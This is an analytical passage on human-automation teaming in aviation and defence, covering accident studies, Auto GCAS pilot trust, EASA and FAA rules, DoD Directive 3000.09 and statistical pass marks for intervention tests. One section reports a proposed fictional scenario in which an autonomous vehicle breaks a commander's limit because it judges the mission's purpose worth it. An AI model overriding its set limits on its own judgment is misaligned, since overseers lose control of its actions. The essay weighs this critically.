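Investigators can reduce this bias by reconstructing the accident from each participant's position. In *Review of the BFU's Überlingen Accident Report*, Johnson (2004) built a more detailed timeline of the collision from the perspectives of both crews and the controller. The timeline shows that the controller could not have known what instructions TCAS was giving the Tupolev crew. It can't show what he was paying attention to, which investigators usually have to infer from what people said and did.

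The causes of the Lion Air crash are hard to separate. The Indonesian report lists nine contributing factors. Molloy (2019) writes in *Lion Air Flight 610* that Boeing's design set off the events, but that the accident would not have happened without the other factors. A correctly calibrated sensor would have prevented this crash, as would a version of MCAS that compared two sensors, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the crash each cause accounts for. It is more useful for engineers to ask which change would also prevent other accidents. That favours the redesign, because sensors can fail for many reasons.

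Accident reports leave out most cases in which people and machines handled the same problem successfully. Suppose 100 crews face a sudden burst of alerts, five crash, and investigators find that all five were confused. If 80 of the 95 crews that recovered were also confused, then 5 of the 85 confused crews crashed, or about 6%, compared with 5% of all crews. Confusion would be a poor predictor of accidents even though it appeared in every accident report.

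The U.S. Army Research Laboratory reports that 18% of Patriot's engagements in the war were attacks on friendly aircraft, which the Army considered unacceptable. That is two engagements out of 11, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%. This percentage is useful for judging how far to trust a decision to fire. The rate per sortie, about one in 20,000 (two attacks in 41,000 sorties), is useful for estimating the danger to a pilot on a mission.

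A few investigations found successful flights to compare with the accident. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped them work out that they should cut power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The BEA also examined about a dozen earlier flights on which Airbus crews had lost their airspeed readings at cruising altitude and kept control.

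These cases show that the situations were survivable, but the circumstances differed, so they are not evidence that the crews who died were careless. The earlier Lion Air crew had a third pilot who could watch and think while the other two flew, and the Air France crew was flying at night in turbulence. The earlier Lion Air crew's success may even have contributed to the Lion Air crash, since their maintenance report omitted some of what had happened and the aircraft flew again the next morning.

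### Human error and automation error

When Fogarty's findings leaked, Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported that they blamed the sailors rather than Aegis. This was accurate in one sense, because the computers had the right data. But engineers had decided how to display those data, and commanders had put the ship among the gunboats. The term "human error" usually refers to a mistake by the last person to operate the controls, even though mistakes by designers and managers are also human errors.

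The term "automation error" can shift blame just as easily. Saying that Patriot misclassified a Tornado leaves out the people who set the classification rules and trained operators to trust them. In the Minab case, "over-reliance on AI" might draw attention away from the decisions to attack so many targets in a day and to cut the staff who checked for civilians. It could also be used to blame junior staff for expectations of the software that others had given them.

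The German investigation of the Überlingen collision named individuals' mistakes as immediate causes and organisations' failures as systemic ones. News accounts that drew on it differed in which they emphasised. Swissinfo's *Crash report blames controller and Russian pilots* described the accident as primarily the result of human error, while FlightGlobal called Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company, the most widely criticised party.

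Investigators disagreed about the crew's role in the crash of flight 302. Ethiopia's final report, published in 2022, attributed the crash to MCAS. The American safety board agreed that MCAS was part of the cause, but objected that the report did not adequately cover how the crew had managed the aircraft's speed and trim. Both countries had an interest in the answer, since Ethiopia owned the airline and the United States was home to the manufacturer, but that is no reason to dismiss either argument. The aircraft should not have needed such a quick and exact response from the crew, though a different response might still have saved it.

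In these cases, describing what each person could see and change at the time is more informative than using the word "error". The Lion Air captain could see the nose dropping and could raise it, but he couldn't see why it kept dropping. Boeing's engineers had years in which they could have connected MCAS to the second sensor.

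## Field studies and surveys of people who use the systems

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter maneuvers the aircraft without the pilot's approval, as MCAS did on the 737 MAX, but F-16 pilots have generally come to trust it. The US Air Force has used it since 2014, so researchers can study pilots who have flown for years with a system whose mistakes could kill them.

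### Taking over at the last moment

Auto GCAS is designed to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The pilot may be disoriented, distracted or unconscious after a hard turn. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, a page by one of the system's developers, cites Air Force statistics that attribute 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

The software uses the jet's position, its performance and a digital map of the terrain to predict whether it will hit the ground. If a crash is imminent, the software rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and then returns control. The pilot can override it or switch it off.

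The designers based the moment of takeover on time, where earlier systems had used height. Suppose a jet is 500 metres above flat ground, flying at 250 metres per second. In a 30-degree dive, a 5 g pull-up costs about 210 metres of height, so the software can wait another 2.3 seconds. In a 60-degree dive the same pull-up costs about 750 metres, so it is already too late. (These figures ignore the time the jet needs to roll level and build up to 5 g.)

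### Why pilots resisted it

ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021) reports that engineers had been working on the system since at least 1983, and that it met "fierce resistance" from pilots even though it could save their lives. Pilots disliked the idea of software taking control. They particularly feared false alarms, because an unnecessary pull-up during a low attack would spoil the attack and could expose the jet to enemy fire.

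*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) reports that the designers responded by ranking three principles: first do no harm, then do not impede the pilot, and last avoid collision, even though preventing crashes was the system's purpose. A system with the opposite ranking would pull up earlier and more often, and pilots might then switch it off.

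To find out how long the software should wait before acting, test pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. The engineers called the interval between that limit and the last possible recovery the "nuisance budget". Software that acts within this interval should rarely interrupt an alert pilot, who would already have pulled up.

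A warning would have left the pilot in control, but an unconscious pilot cannot respond to it, and a disoriented one may respond wrongly. Airliners rely on terrain warnings, and the International Air Transport Association found that pilots did not respond adequately in 47% of the 51 accidents and incidents it examined. That sample probably overstates the problem, because flights are less likely to end in an accident or incident when the crew responds promptly.

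### Counting the saves

Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Its page is undated, but *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) gives the same figures, so they may be out of date. The Air Force Research Laboratory had counted 11 pilots and 10 aircraft by July 2021, and its undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft.

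Organisations also disagree about what counts as a save. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force Safety Center counted three saves of F-22s, while Lockheed Martin counted one. Both counts included a 2020 flight in which a disoriented pilot had rolled almost upside down and was diving at about 600 mph. The software recovered the jet about 2,600 feet above the ground.

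In one of the disputed cases, over the Gulf of Mexico in 2016, the software only sounded an alert. The F-22 was 1,540 feet above the sea and descending at 9,400 feet per minute, about ten seconds from the water. The pilot recovered without further help. The Safety Center called this a save because the pilot had not realised the danger and would probably have hit the water or flown below the aircraft's preset minimum altitude. Any count of saves depends on judgments like this about what would have happened without the software.

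A count of saves also leaves out any failures, just as accident reports leave out successes. Even if Auto GCAS had never failed in service, 12 successes in 12 emergencies would be consistent with a true success rate as low as 78%, at the 95% confidence level. Testing provides stronger evidence. Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 test flights without a failure, which suggests a failure rate below 0.2% under the conditions tested. But those conditions may not include the terrain, weather and faults that squadrons encounter.

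Comparing crash rates per flying hour in F-16s with and without the system would be more informative than counting saves. The comparison would have to account for other differences between the groups, since newer jets received the system first and may fly different missions.

### What pilots told the researchers

Lyons and colleagues gave test pilots an online survey and then interviewed 15 of them at Edwards Air Force Base for 20 to 60 minutes each. The lack of false alarms did most to build their trust. They also valued the system's reliability in tests and its choice of manoeuvre, a wings-level pull-up, which they had learned to do themselves. Two arrows on the head-up display moved towards each other as a takeover approached, which helped pilots anticipate it.

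These pilots had unusually good reasons to trust the system because they had deliberately triggered it and watched it work, whereas an ordinary pilot might fly for years without needing it. The research team included people from NASA's flight research centre and the Air Force's F-16 test force. These connections gave the team access to people whom few researchers can interview, but they may also have made pilots reluctant to criticise the system.

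The researchers then interviewed operational F-16 pilots, and *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports the first year of those interviews. The pilots generally trusted the system, and news of pilots it had saved strengthened their trust. They kept some healthy scepticism and tended to blame faults on hardware. They also said that triggering the system did not harm a pilot's reputation, which matters because a pilot who expected ridicule for needing it might prefer to switch it off.

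*Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019) surveyed 142 operational F-16 pilots and found that those who considered the system useful were much more likely to report using it. Ease of use had a weaker relationship with perceived usefulness. The survey can't establish whether pilots use the system because they find it useful or come to find it useful after using it. Aircraft records of when pilots switched the system off would show whether their behaviour matched their answers.

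Records could also show whether pilots take more risks. Lyons and colleagues worried that pilots might use the arrows to judge how low they could fly, and Ho and colleagues found that the arrows could change how pilots flew. In an AFRL article, an officer who directed tests of the F-35 warned that pilots "cannot use Auto GCAS as a crutch".

The designers expected the system to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of crashes that had happened before. At that rate, pilots would have to get into 50 times as many deadly dives before the system's benefit disappeared. But the estimate is based on crashes among pilots who had no such protection. If pilots rely on the system to fly in new and more dangerous ways, it may prevent a smaller share of crashes.

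### Automation on ordinary airline flights

Auto GCAS takes over for a few seconds in a rare emergency, whereas airline crews use automation for most of every flight. Researchers study these crews through line observations, in which a trained observer sits in the cockpit during a normal flight and records problems, errors and how the crew responds. Airlines keep the results confidential so that pilots have less reason to act differently when observed, although some probably still follow procedures more carefully than usual.

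In 2013 a joint government and industry working group in the United States published a review of line observations, accident investigations and pilots' incident reports. It found that crews still became confused about the automation's mode and made mistakes when programming the flight computer. It also found weaknesses in manual flying, and some pilots relied too much on automation and were slow to intervene.

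Mode confusion can arise from a small mistake. On some Airbus aircraft, one knob sets either the angle or the rate of descent, depending on the mode. A crew that enters 3.3 expecting a slope of 3.3 degrees may command a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, about four times as steep at a typical approach speed. If the crew sees the descent rate and corrects it, there is no accident to investigate, but an observer in the cockpit would still record the error and the correction.

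The working group also found that pilots routinely dealt with malfunctions and other problems before they became dangerous, which accident reports rarely show. However, an observer on a line flight can see a pilot look at a display but can't tell whether the pilot has understood it.

In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) urged airlines to encourage more manual flying, after an analysis of normal flights, incidents and accidents found an increase in handling errors. The increase is consistent with Bainbridge's argument that skills fade without use, but changes in pilots' training and experience could also have contributed.

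Pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system that NASA runs for the FAA. In these reports, crews can explain why they misunderstood a mode, which a flight recorder can't show, but the number of reports is a poor measure of how often crews make such errors. Suppose crews make 1,000 mode errors, notice 700 of them and report a tenth of those, producing 70 reports. If they report a fifth of the errors they notice after a safety campaign, the number of reports doubles to 140 even though they make no more errors. Neither count includes the 300 errors that nobody noticed, which may be the most dangerous.

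### What people say about automation

Attitude surveys can show what users expect and fear, but users' confidence may not match their ability. Feltman, Kelley and Curry (2018) found in *Army aviators' perceptions of advanced cockpit aircraft* that US Army aviators' views on automation and skill retention differed with experience. More experienced aviators showed some distrust of automation and possibly too much confidence in their basic flying skills, though only a flying test could show whether that confidence was justified.

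The consequences people have in mind also affect their answers. *Findings from interviews with pilots on spatial disorientation* reports that 13 pilots differed widely on cockpit technology that might help a disoriented pilot. One who had flown military, commercial and light aircraft pointed out that a light aircraft has no ejection seat. Participants thought pilots of such aircraft might be more willing to accept help. The idea is worth testing, but the sample is too small to give a reliable estimate of what pilots think.

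Answers to questions about future systems are even harder to interpret. Researchers interviewed more than 160 fighter pilots about an automatic system for avoiding mid-air collisions and an autonomous wingman. The pilots could draw on their experience with other aircraft and automation, but their views of the wingman were predictions.

When researchers ask airline pilots whether flying with fewer crew is acceptable, the pilots may be judging the software, the workload or the threat to their jobs, and a single question would not separate these concerns. Similarly, an officer who supports "AI in targeting" may be thinking of software that sorts satellite images, while another who opposes it may be thinking of a weapon that chooses whom to kill. Researchers can make the answers more useful by describing a specific task, how often the machine fails and who makes the final decision.

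### Whether trust carries over to a broader agent

Several things made Auto GCAS easier for pilots to trust. Pilots agree with its purpose, which is to keep the aircraft from hitting the ground. They can predict what it will do because it has only one basic manoeuvre, and they can usually tell afterwards whether it was right. It also acts only when waiting could be fatal, so an unnecessary pull-up is normally far less harmful than a missed one.

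A patrol jet that leaves its area to investigate a contact has few of these advantages. The pilot may disagree with its priorities, not know what it will do next, and never learn whether leaving was the right decision. A good record of avoiding ground collisions is not evidence of how well software makes such choices.

Soldiers have been less trusting of machines with broader roles. In *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, crews reported low to moderate trust, did many tasks manually and were slow to adopt the technology despite substantial training. The researchers suggest this was partly because the technology was new to the crews and early in its development. F-16 pilots also resisted early versions of Auto GCAS, so soldiers may still come to trust the vehicles.

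Trust in a complex aircraft can also change as people gain experience with it. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 200 hours of tests between 2021 and 2023 of an aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot aboard. It describes changes in people's trust and in how much trust they needed before relying on the aircraft.

Some evidence suggests that people judge machines separately. Lyons told PsyPost that a study of fighter pilots and drones found no sign that bad experiences with one technology reduced trust in others. If good experiences with one technology also don't affect trust in others, pilots who trust Auto GCAS will, reasonably, have to learn to trust an uncrewed wingman from scratch.

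The design of Auto GCAS may transfer to other systems more easily than pilots' trust in it. It is an example of *run-time assurance*, in which a separate monitor watches the main controller and intervenes only when safety is at risk. In Auto GCAS the main controller is usually the pilot, but *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) notes that a monitor can also supervise complex software whose safety is hard to verify. A pilot could then trust the monitor to stop a patrol jet from hitting the ground without trusting the tactics of the software flying it.

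This becomes harder as the monitor's task gets broader. Engineers can map the ground in advance because it doesn't move, but to avoid other aircraft, the monitor also has to know where they are and where they are going. In 2021 AFRL said that a gap in the data link was preventing the introduction of a system that would avoid both the ground and other aircraft. To stop an agent from attacking a friendly aircraft, a monitor would have to recognise that the aircraft was friendly, which is one of the judgments pilots find hardest to trust to the agent.

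## What regulators and defence ministries require as proof

The engineers who built Auto GCAS could test its main goal directly, because a recovery either clears the ground or doesn't. Findings about teamwork are harder to turn into requirements. A regulator has to restate each finding as a rule about the equipment or its users, decide what evidence would show compliance, and set a pass mark, which many rules on human-machine teams lack.

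In 1996 a human factors team at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reported that pilots had trouble understanding their automation. Seventeen years later, in 2013, the FAA adopted a rule that cockpit equipment in airliners must behave predictably and let the crew intervene "in a manner appropriate to the task". The rule gives no time limit or error rate, so manufacturers and the FAA must decide what is appropriate for each design.

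### Europe's levels of AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by how it shares work with the person using it. EASA (2026) set out four levels in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities.

| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Information automation | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision | Sorts engine data for later study |
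| 1. Assistance | Supports a person's analysis or decision | Suggests an airport for a diversion |
| 2. Cooperation or collaboration | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Replans the route and flies it while the pilot supervises |
| 3. Advanced automation | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | Flies a cargo drone and alerts a remote operator if something goes wrong |

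AIN (2024) reported that EASA introduced Level 2 as "human-AI teaming". An unofficial summary by mefby applies the term only to collaboration, in which the person and the machine pursue a shared goal, and not to cooperation, in which the machine helps the person reach their own goal. For example, software that flies a diversion the pilot has chosen is cooperating. It would be collaborating if it worked out with the pilot whether to divert.

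### What an applicant would have to show

EASA's 2024 guidance for developers requires more of collaborating systems than of any other kind. The software has to maintain its own picture of the situation, support the pilot's, and help keep the two consistent. After a fuel leak, for instance, it should share its diagnosis, the plan it recommends and the likely consequences. Its explanations must be clear and arrive in time for the pilot to use them, and it must indicate how reliable its output is. It must also be able to propose a new division of tasks and accept one from the pilot.

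A company can easily show that its software has these functions, but proving that they work is harder. Testers could freeze a simulation and compare the pilot's picture of the situation with the software's, but the guidance sets no score that would count as shared awareness. In Bansal's experiments, explanations led people to accept wrong answers as well as right ones, so an applicant should have to show that explanations help pilots reject more bad advice, not just that pilots find them clear.

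EASA accepts that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. But its paper also proposes that a tool may not need formal approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output. That is sensible if the person does verify it, but the students Skitka studied often did not, so a regulator should also ask for evidence of the checking.

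These requirements were still proposals in 2026. EASA published draft specifications on trustworthy AI in November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the specifications cover Levels 1 and 2, and that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply them to particular fields of aviation. In June 2026 EASA released draft guidance on Level 3, which includes operations with no human user present, and invited comments until 12 August.

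### One pilot at the controls in cruise

Long flights carry extra pilots so that crew members can take turns to rest. Some manufacturers and airlines would like to leave one pilot at the controls during the cruise while the other rests, which would let some of these flights operate with only two pilots. A 2025 study for EASA could not sufficiently show that, with today's cockpits, this would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls.

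The study identified several problems with leaving one pilot alone at the controls while the other rests. The lone pilot might fall ill or become drowsy without anyone noticing, would have nobody to catch their mistakes, and would need toilet breaks. The resting pilot could take over, but people think poorly for a while after waking. The captain of Air France 447 had just returned from his rest when he failed to work out what was wrong, even though he had two colleagues to brief him.

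Laboratory evidence gives less support to the point about mistakes, because Skitka's pairs followed wrong automated advice as often as people working alone did. The other reasons don't depend on cross-checking. The conclusion is only that nobody has proved the arrangement safe enough, so better technology could change it. Software that reliably detected an unconscious pilot would address one concern, but it would not help a pilot who had just woken up.

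### The FAA's approach

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) has no teaming level. It describes AI systems as tools and advises against treating them as people, because this makes it unclear who is responsible. It favours introducing AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses, and building on existing safety rules.

The FAA also distinguishes AI that engineers train and then freeze from AI that keeps learning in service. Test results for the first kind stay valid until someone changes the software, but results for the second can go out of date without anyone issuing an update.

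The disagreement over the word "teammate" may matter little to an applicant, because European rules for airliners also require equipment to behave predictably and let the crew intervene. The applicant would therefore need much the same evidence about its pilots in either jurisdiction. EASA's guidance goes further and also covers what information the software has about the situation.

### What Directive 3000.09 demands

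The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to control the weapon at every moment. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) notes that the phrase has no agreed definition, and that US diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate because the right level depends on the situation. That is a fair reason for flexibility, but the vagueness leaves testers without a standard.

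Other parts of the directive are easier to test. The weapon must work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. If it cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or ask for further instructions. Its controls must show trained operators which actions are theirs and which are the machine's, what state the system is in, and how to switch functions on and off. The directive also makes a senior official responsible for overseeing work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but sets none itself.

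Each weapon also needs its own training, doctrine and tactics. One way to test the training would be to ask operators to predict where the system will fail. In a similar test by researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a small group studied examples of an image classifier's successes and mistakes and could then correctly predict how it would perform.

Most autonomous weapons need senior approval before development and again before fielding. A substantial change to their algorithms, targets or environment can require a new review. Weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks don't need this approval if an operator supervises them, but they still need testing. The exemption is practical because nobody can choose each target during such an attack. However, the operator also has very little time to catch the weapon's mistakes, as Patriot operators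 found in 2003.

The directive covers only weapon systems. Just Security notes that it is unclear whether this includes AI that proposes courses of action. Software like Maven can therefore influence what a weapon hits, even though it may not have to meet the directive's standards for testing and controls.

The 2023 version may no longer be current. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, dated 5 June 2026, ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and yearly reviews after that. In late July, Just Security described the update as still pending.

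NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, describes revised US military doctrine on choosing targets, approved in April 2026. The doctrine expects a move from people starting actions to AI starting them while people monitor. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If that move happens, testers will need to pay more attention to whether people notice errors, because people monitor poorly in much of the research.

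### Command and control in allied doctrine

NATO's principles for military AI, adopted in 2021, include reliability, explainability and "governability". Governability means that people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off, and is close to a US principle of the same name. Britain's 2022 policy opposes AI weapons that operate without meaningful human involvement suited to the context. The policy's wording covers a weapon's whole life cycle, so this involvement can include the choices people make when they design the weapon and set its limits. A 2024 Ministry of Defence publication, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, sets out how project teams should apply the policy's ethical principles.

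Allied doctrine also has a well-developed account of delegation, called *mission command*, in which a commander explains a mission's purpose and limits, then leaves subordinates to decide how to carry it out. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose extending mission command to machines. They contrast it with "meaningful human control", which they define as direct oversight of a system's actions by someone who can intervene. They argue that such control fails when an enemy cuts the link to the machine, and that it sacrifices much of the speed that made the machine attractive.

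One example is a fictional robot vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a route, prioritises concealment over speed, and tells the vehicle to report any detour that would lengthen the trip by more than 5%. When a fallen tree forces a 7% detour, the vehicle's message doesn't get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway because the purpose is to save the soldier's life, and the commander approves once the message arrives. The vehicle would have waited by the tree if a person had to approve every such decision.

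Hepworth and colleagues wrote a fictional scenario in which the vehicle was right to break a limit, but they report no test of such a system. They concede that mutual trust, a central principle of mission command, doesn't apply to machines in the usual sense, although a commander can have confidence in one. A human subordinate knows when to break a limit partly through years of training and a shared culture.

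When command replaces control, developers therefore have to prove that the machine will stay within the commander's intent when nobody can step in, rather than that a person can step in. Testers could give the vehicle many situations in which its limits conflict with its purpose, including some in which it should wait, and compare its choices with those of experienced commanders. The commanders might disagree, which would make a pass mark hard to set.

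Directive 3000.09 would also hold a weapon to a stricter rule than the vehicle faced. If the weapon could not complete an attack as its commander intended, it would have to stop or ask its operator, so a failed message would not justify continuing.

### Turning one requirement into a test

Testers can measure something relevant to each of these demands, but they have no agreed standard to compare the result with.

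| Requirement | What testers can measure | What remains undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Shared awareness | Whether the pilot's and machine's pictures match each other and the facts | How close the match must be |
| Explanation | Whether people accept good advice and reject bad advice more often | How much improvement is enough |
| Intervention | Time from the first sign of trouble to the right action | What delay and failure rate are acceptable |
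| Human judgement | Whether operators refuse wrong targets | What level of judgement is "appropriate" |

Hepworth and colleagues list intervention among the usual elements of meaningful human control, meaning that the operator needs an effective way to step in and enough time to use it.

Suppose the requirement is that a pilot can stop a patrol jet from flying too close to a friendly aircraft. In a simulator, the pilot is flying an F-22 and answering a radio call when the jet turns towards a tanker 12 kilometres away. The two aircraft close at 300 metres per second and must stay at least 1.5 kilometres apart. The time before they break that limit is

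(12,000 − 1,500) / 300 = 35 seconds

The pilot's order takes one second to reach the jet, which then needs four seconds to turn away. That leaves the pilot 30 seconds to notice the jet's initial turn, decide what to do and send the order. Timing has to start at that initial turn. If it started when a warning sounded, the test would leave out the time a busy pilot takes to notice a problem without a warning.

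An average time would be a poor pass mark, because a group that averaged 15 seconds could include pilots who took 40. A better one is that testers must be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of pilots would miss the deadline. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With 300 trials and no failures, the 95% upper bound on *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.99%, so the design just passes. With one failure, testers would need at least 473 trials to support the same claim.

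This pass mark is hard on good designs as well as bad ones:

| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 300 trials |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 74% |

A design twice as good as required would fail the test more than three-quarters of the time, so a manufacturer would need to aim well below 1% or pay for a much larger test.

The trials must also be independent. If 30 pilots each flew ten trials, a pilot who rarely looked at the jet might fail several of them, and every pilot would expect a bad turn after the first. In the worst case, the 300 trials would provide only as much evidence as 30, and the upper bound would be 9.5%. To avoid both problems, testers would need 300 pilots who each faced one surprise, which may be more than an air force can spare.

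A pilot who overrode every turn would pass this test. Testers therefore need to mix in sound but unexpected turns and set a second pass mark for unnecessary overrides. They would also have to judge beforehand which turns were sound, as the proposed manual for supervising agents would require.

Even a perfect result would be little evidence of how pilots would handle other faults, or several alerts at once, as the 737 MAX crews faced. It would not show how pilots react after the jet has flown for a year without error. If an enemy jams the link, the pilot can't step in. A 1% failure rate is also far from the standard for airliners, where regulators expect any system failure that would destroy the aircraft to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody could demonstrate that rate by testing pilots, so designers have to get most of the safety from other measures, such as keeping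 the jet in its own altitude band.

### The Navy's research priorities

Better tests depend on measures and simulators that researchers have yet to develop. The National Academies listed 57 research objectives in their 2022 report and concluded that it was "not possible to fully prioritize them", because all were important. The US Navy wanted a shorter list that it could fund. It brought 23 experts in human factors and computer science, along with three serving sailors, to a workshop at the Naval Information Warfare Center Pacific, which produced five priorities:

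- In the near term, develop measures of how effective a human-AI team is.
- Also in the near term, build testbeds in which to study such teams.
- In the medium term, work out how people and AI should share tasks, beyond simply allocating functions to one or the other.
- In the long term, develop AI that is aware of its human teammates.
- Also in the long term, establish development teams that combine several disciplines.

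The first two priorities suggest that defence ministries are asking for evidence before researchers have agreed how to produce it. The fourth priority is awkward for EASA, which already asks in its guidance that collaborating systems support shared awareness. An applicant could meet that request in a limited way, for instance by tracking which messages the pilot has read, but the Navy's timetable implies that software with a fuller model of its teammates is a long way off.

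The Navy also wants to spread control of uncrewed vehicles across several commands, but most existing methods measure a few people working with one machine. In the intervention test, testers knew whose reaction to time. If three commands shared a drone, testers would first have to find out who believed they were responsible for stopping it.

### Whether human-factors testing slows fielding

Critics of the Pentagon's approval process argue that delay can also lead to deaths, because troops without a defence against drones are in danger while officials review one. The Atlantic Council quotes two former US defence leaders who blame multiple levels of review on a lack of incentives "to be bold and to move fast". In September 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth signed a memo on counter-drone systems, instructing commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. ExecutiveGov's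 *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that the memo also bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use, and allows interim approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk.

The pressure extends beyond counter-drone systems. A memo signed two days later calls for a new way of buying autonomous systems, with an emphasis on rapid testing and fielding, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The Army wants to speed up the fielding of several kinds of autonomous system by the 2028 fiscal year, including some that work with crewed vehicles.

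None of this shows that human-factors tests cause much of the delay. In the Atlantic Council's most detailed example, the Army wanted an electronic warfare algorithm that the Navy had developed. The Navy's laboratory took nine months to approve the transfer, and after 18 months officials found the agreement inadequate. The delay came from lawyers and paperwork rather than experiments with operators. The Atlantic Council wants both faster procurement and more rigorous testing with users in realistic conditions.

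Skipping tests can also slow adoption. Service members who received a poorly tested AI prototype from its developers immediately distrusted it and made little use of it, and two weeks of software patches did not restore their trust. Hegseth recognises part of this problem in his memo, under which a purchase counts as a success only once trained people can use the system lawfully and safely.

Some tests still lose more lives through delay than they save by finding faults. In an invented example, a new system would save one aircrew a year, so delaying it two months for a test would lose about 0.17 crews on average. If the test has a 10% chance of finding a fault that would otherwise kill two crews, it saves 0.2 crews on average and is just worth running. At a 5% chance it saves only 0.1, and the military should field the system sooner. A programme could use its own estimates to decide which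 tests to keep.

Reusing earlier results is a good way to save time if the people, as well as the equipment, are similar. A rested crew on a quiet base may stop a bad engagement that a tired crew on a ship would miss. If officials treat both as the same use of the same system, the rule against repeated reviews could rule out the test most likely to find the difference.
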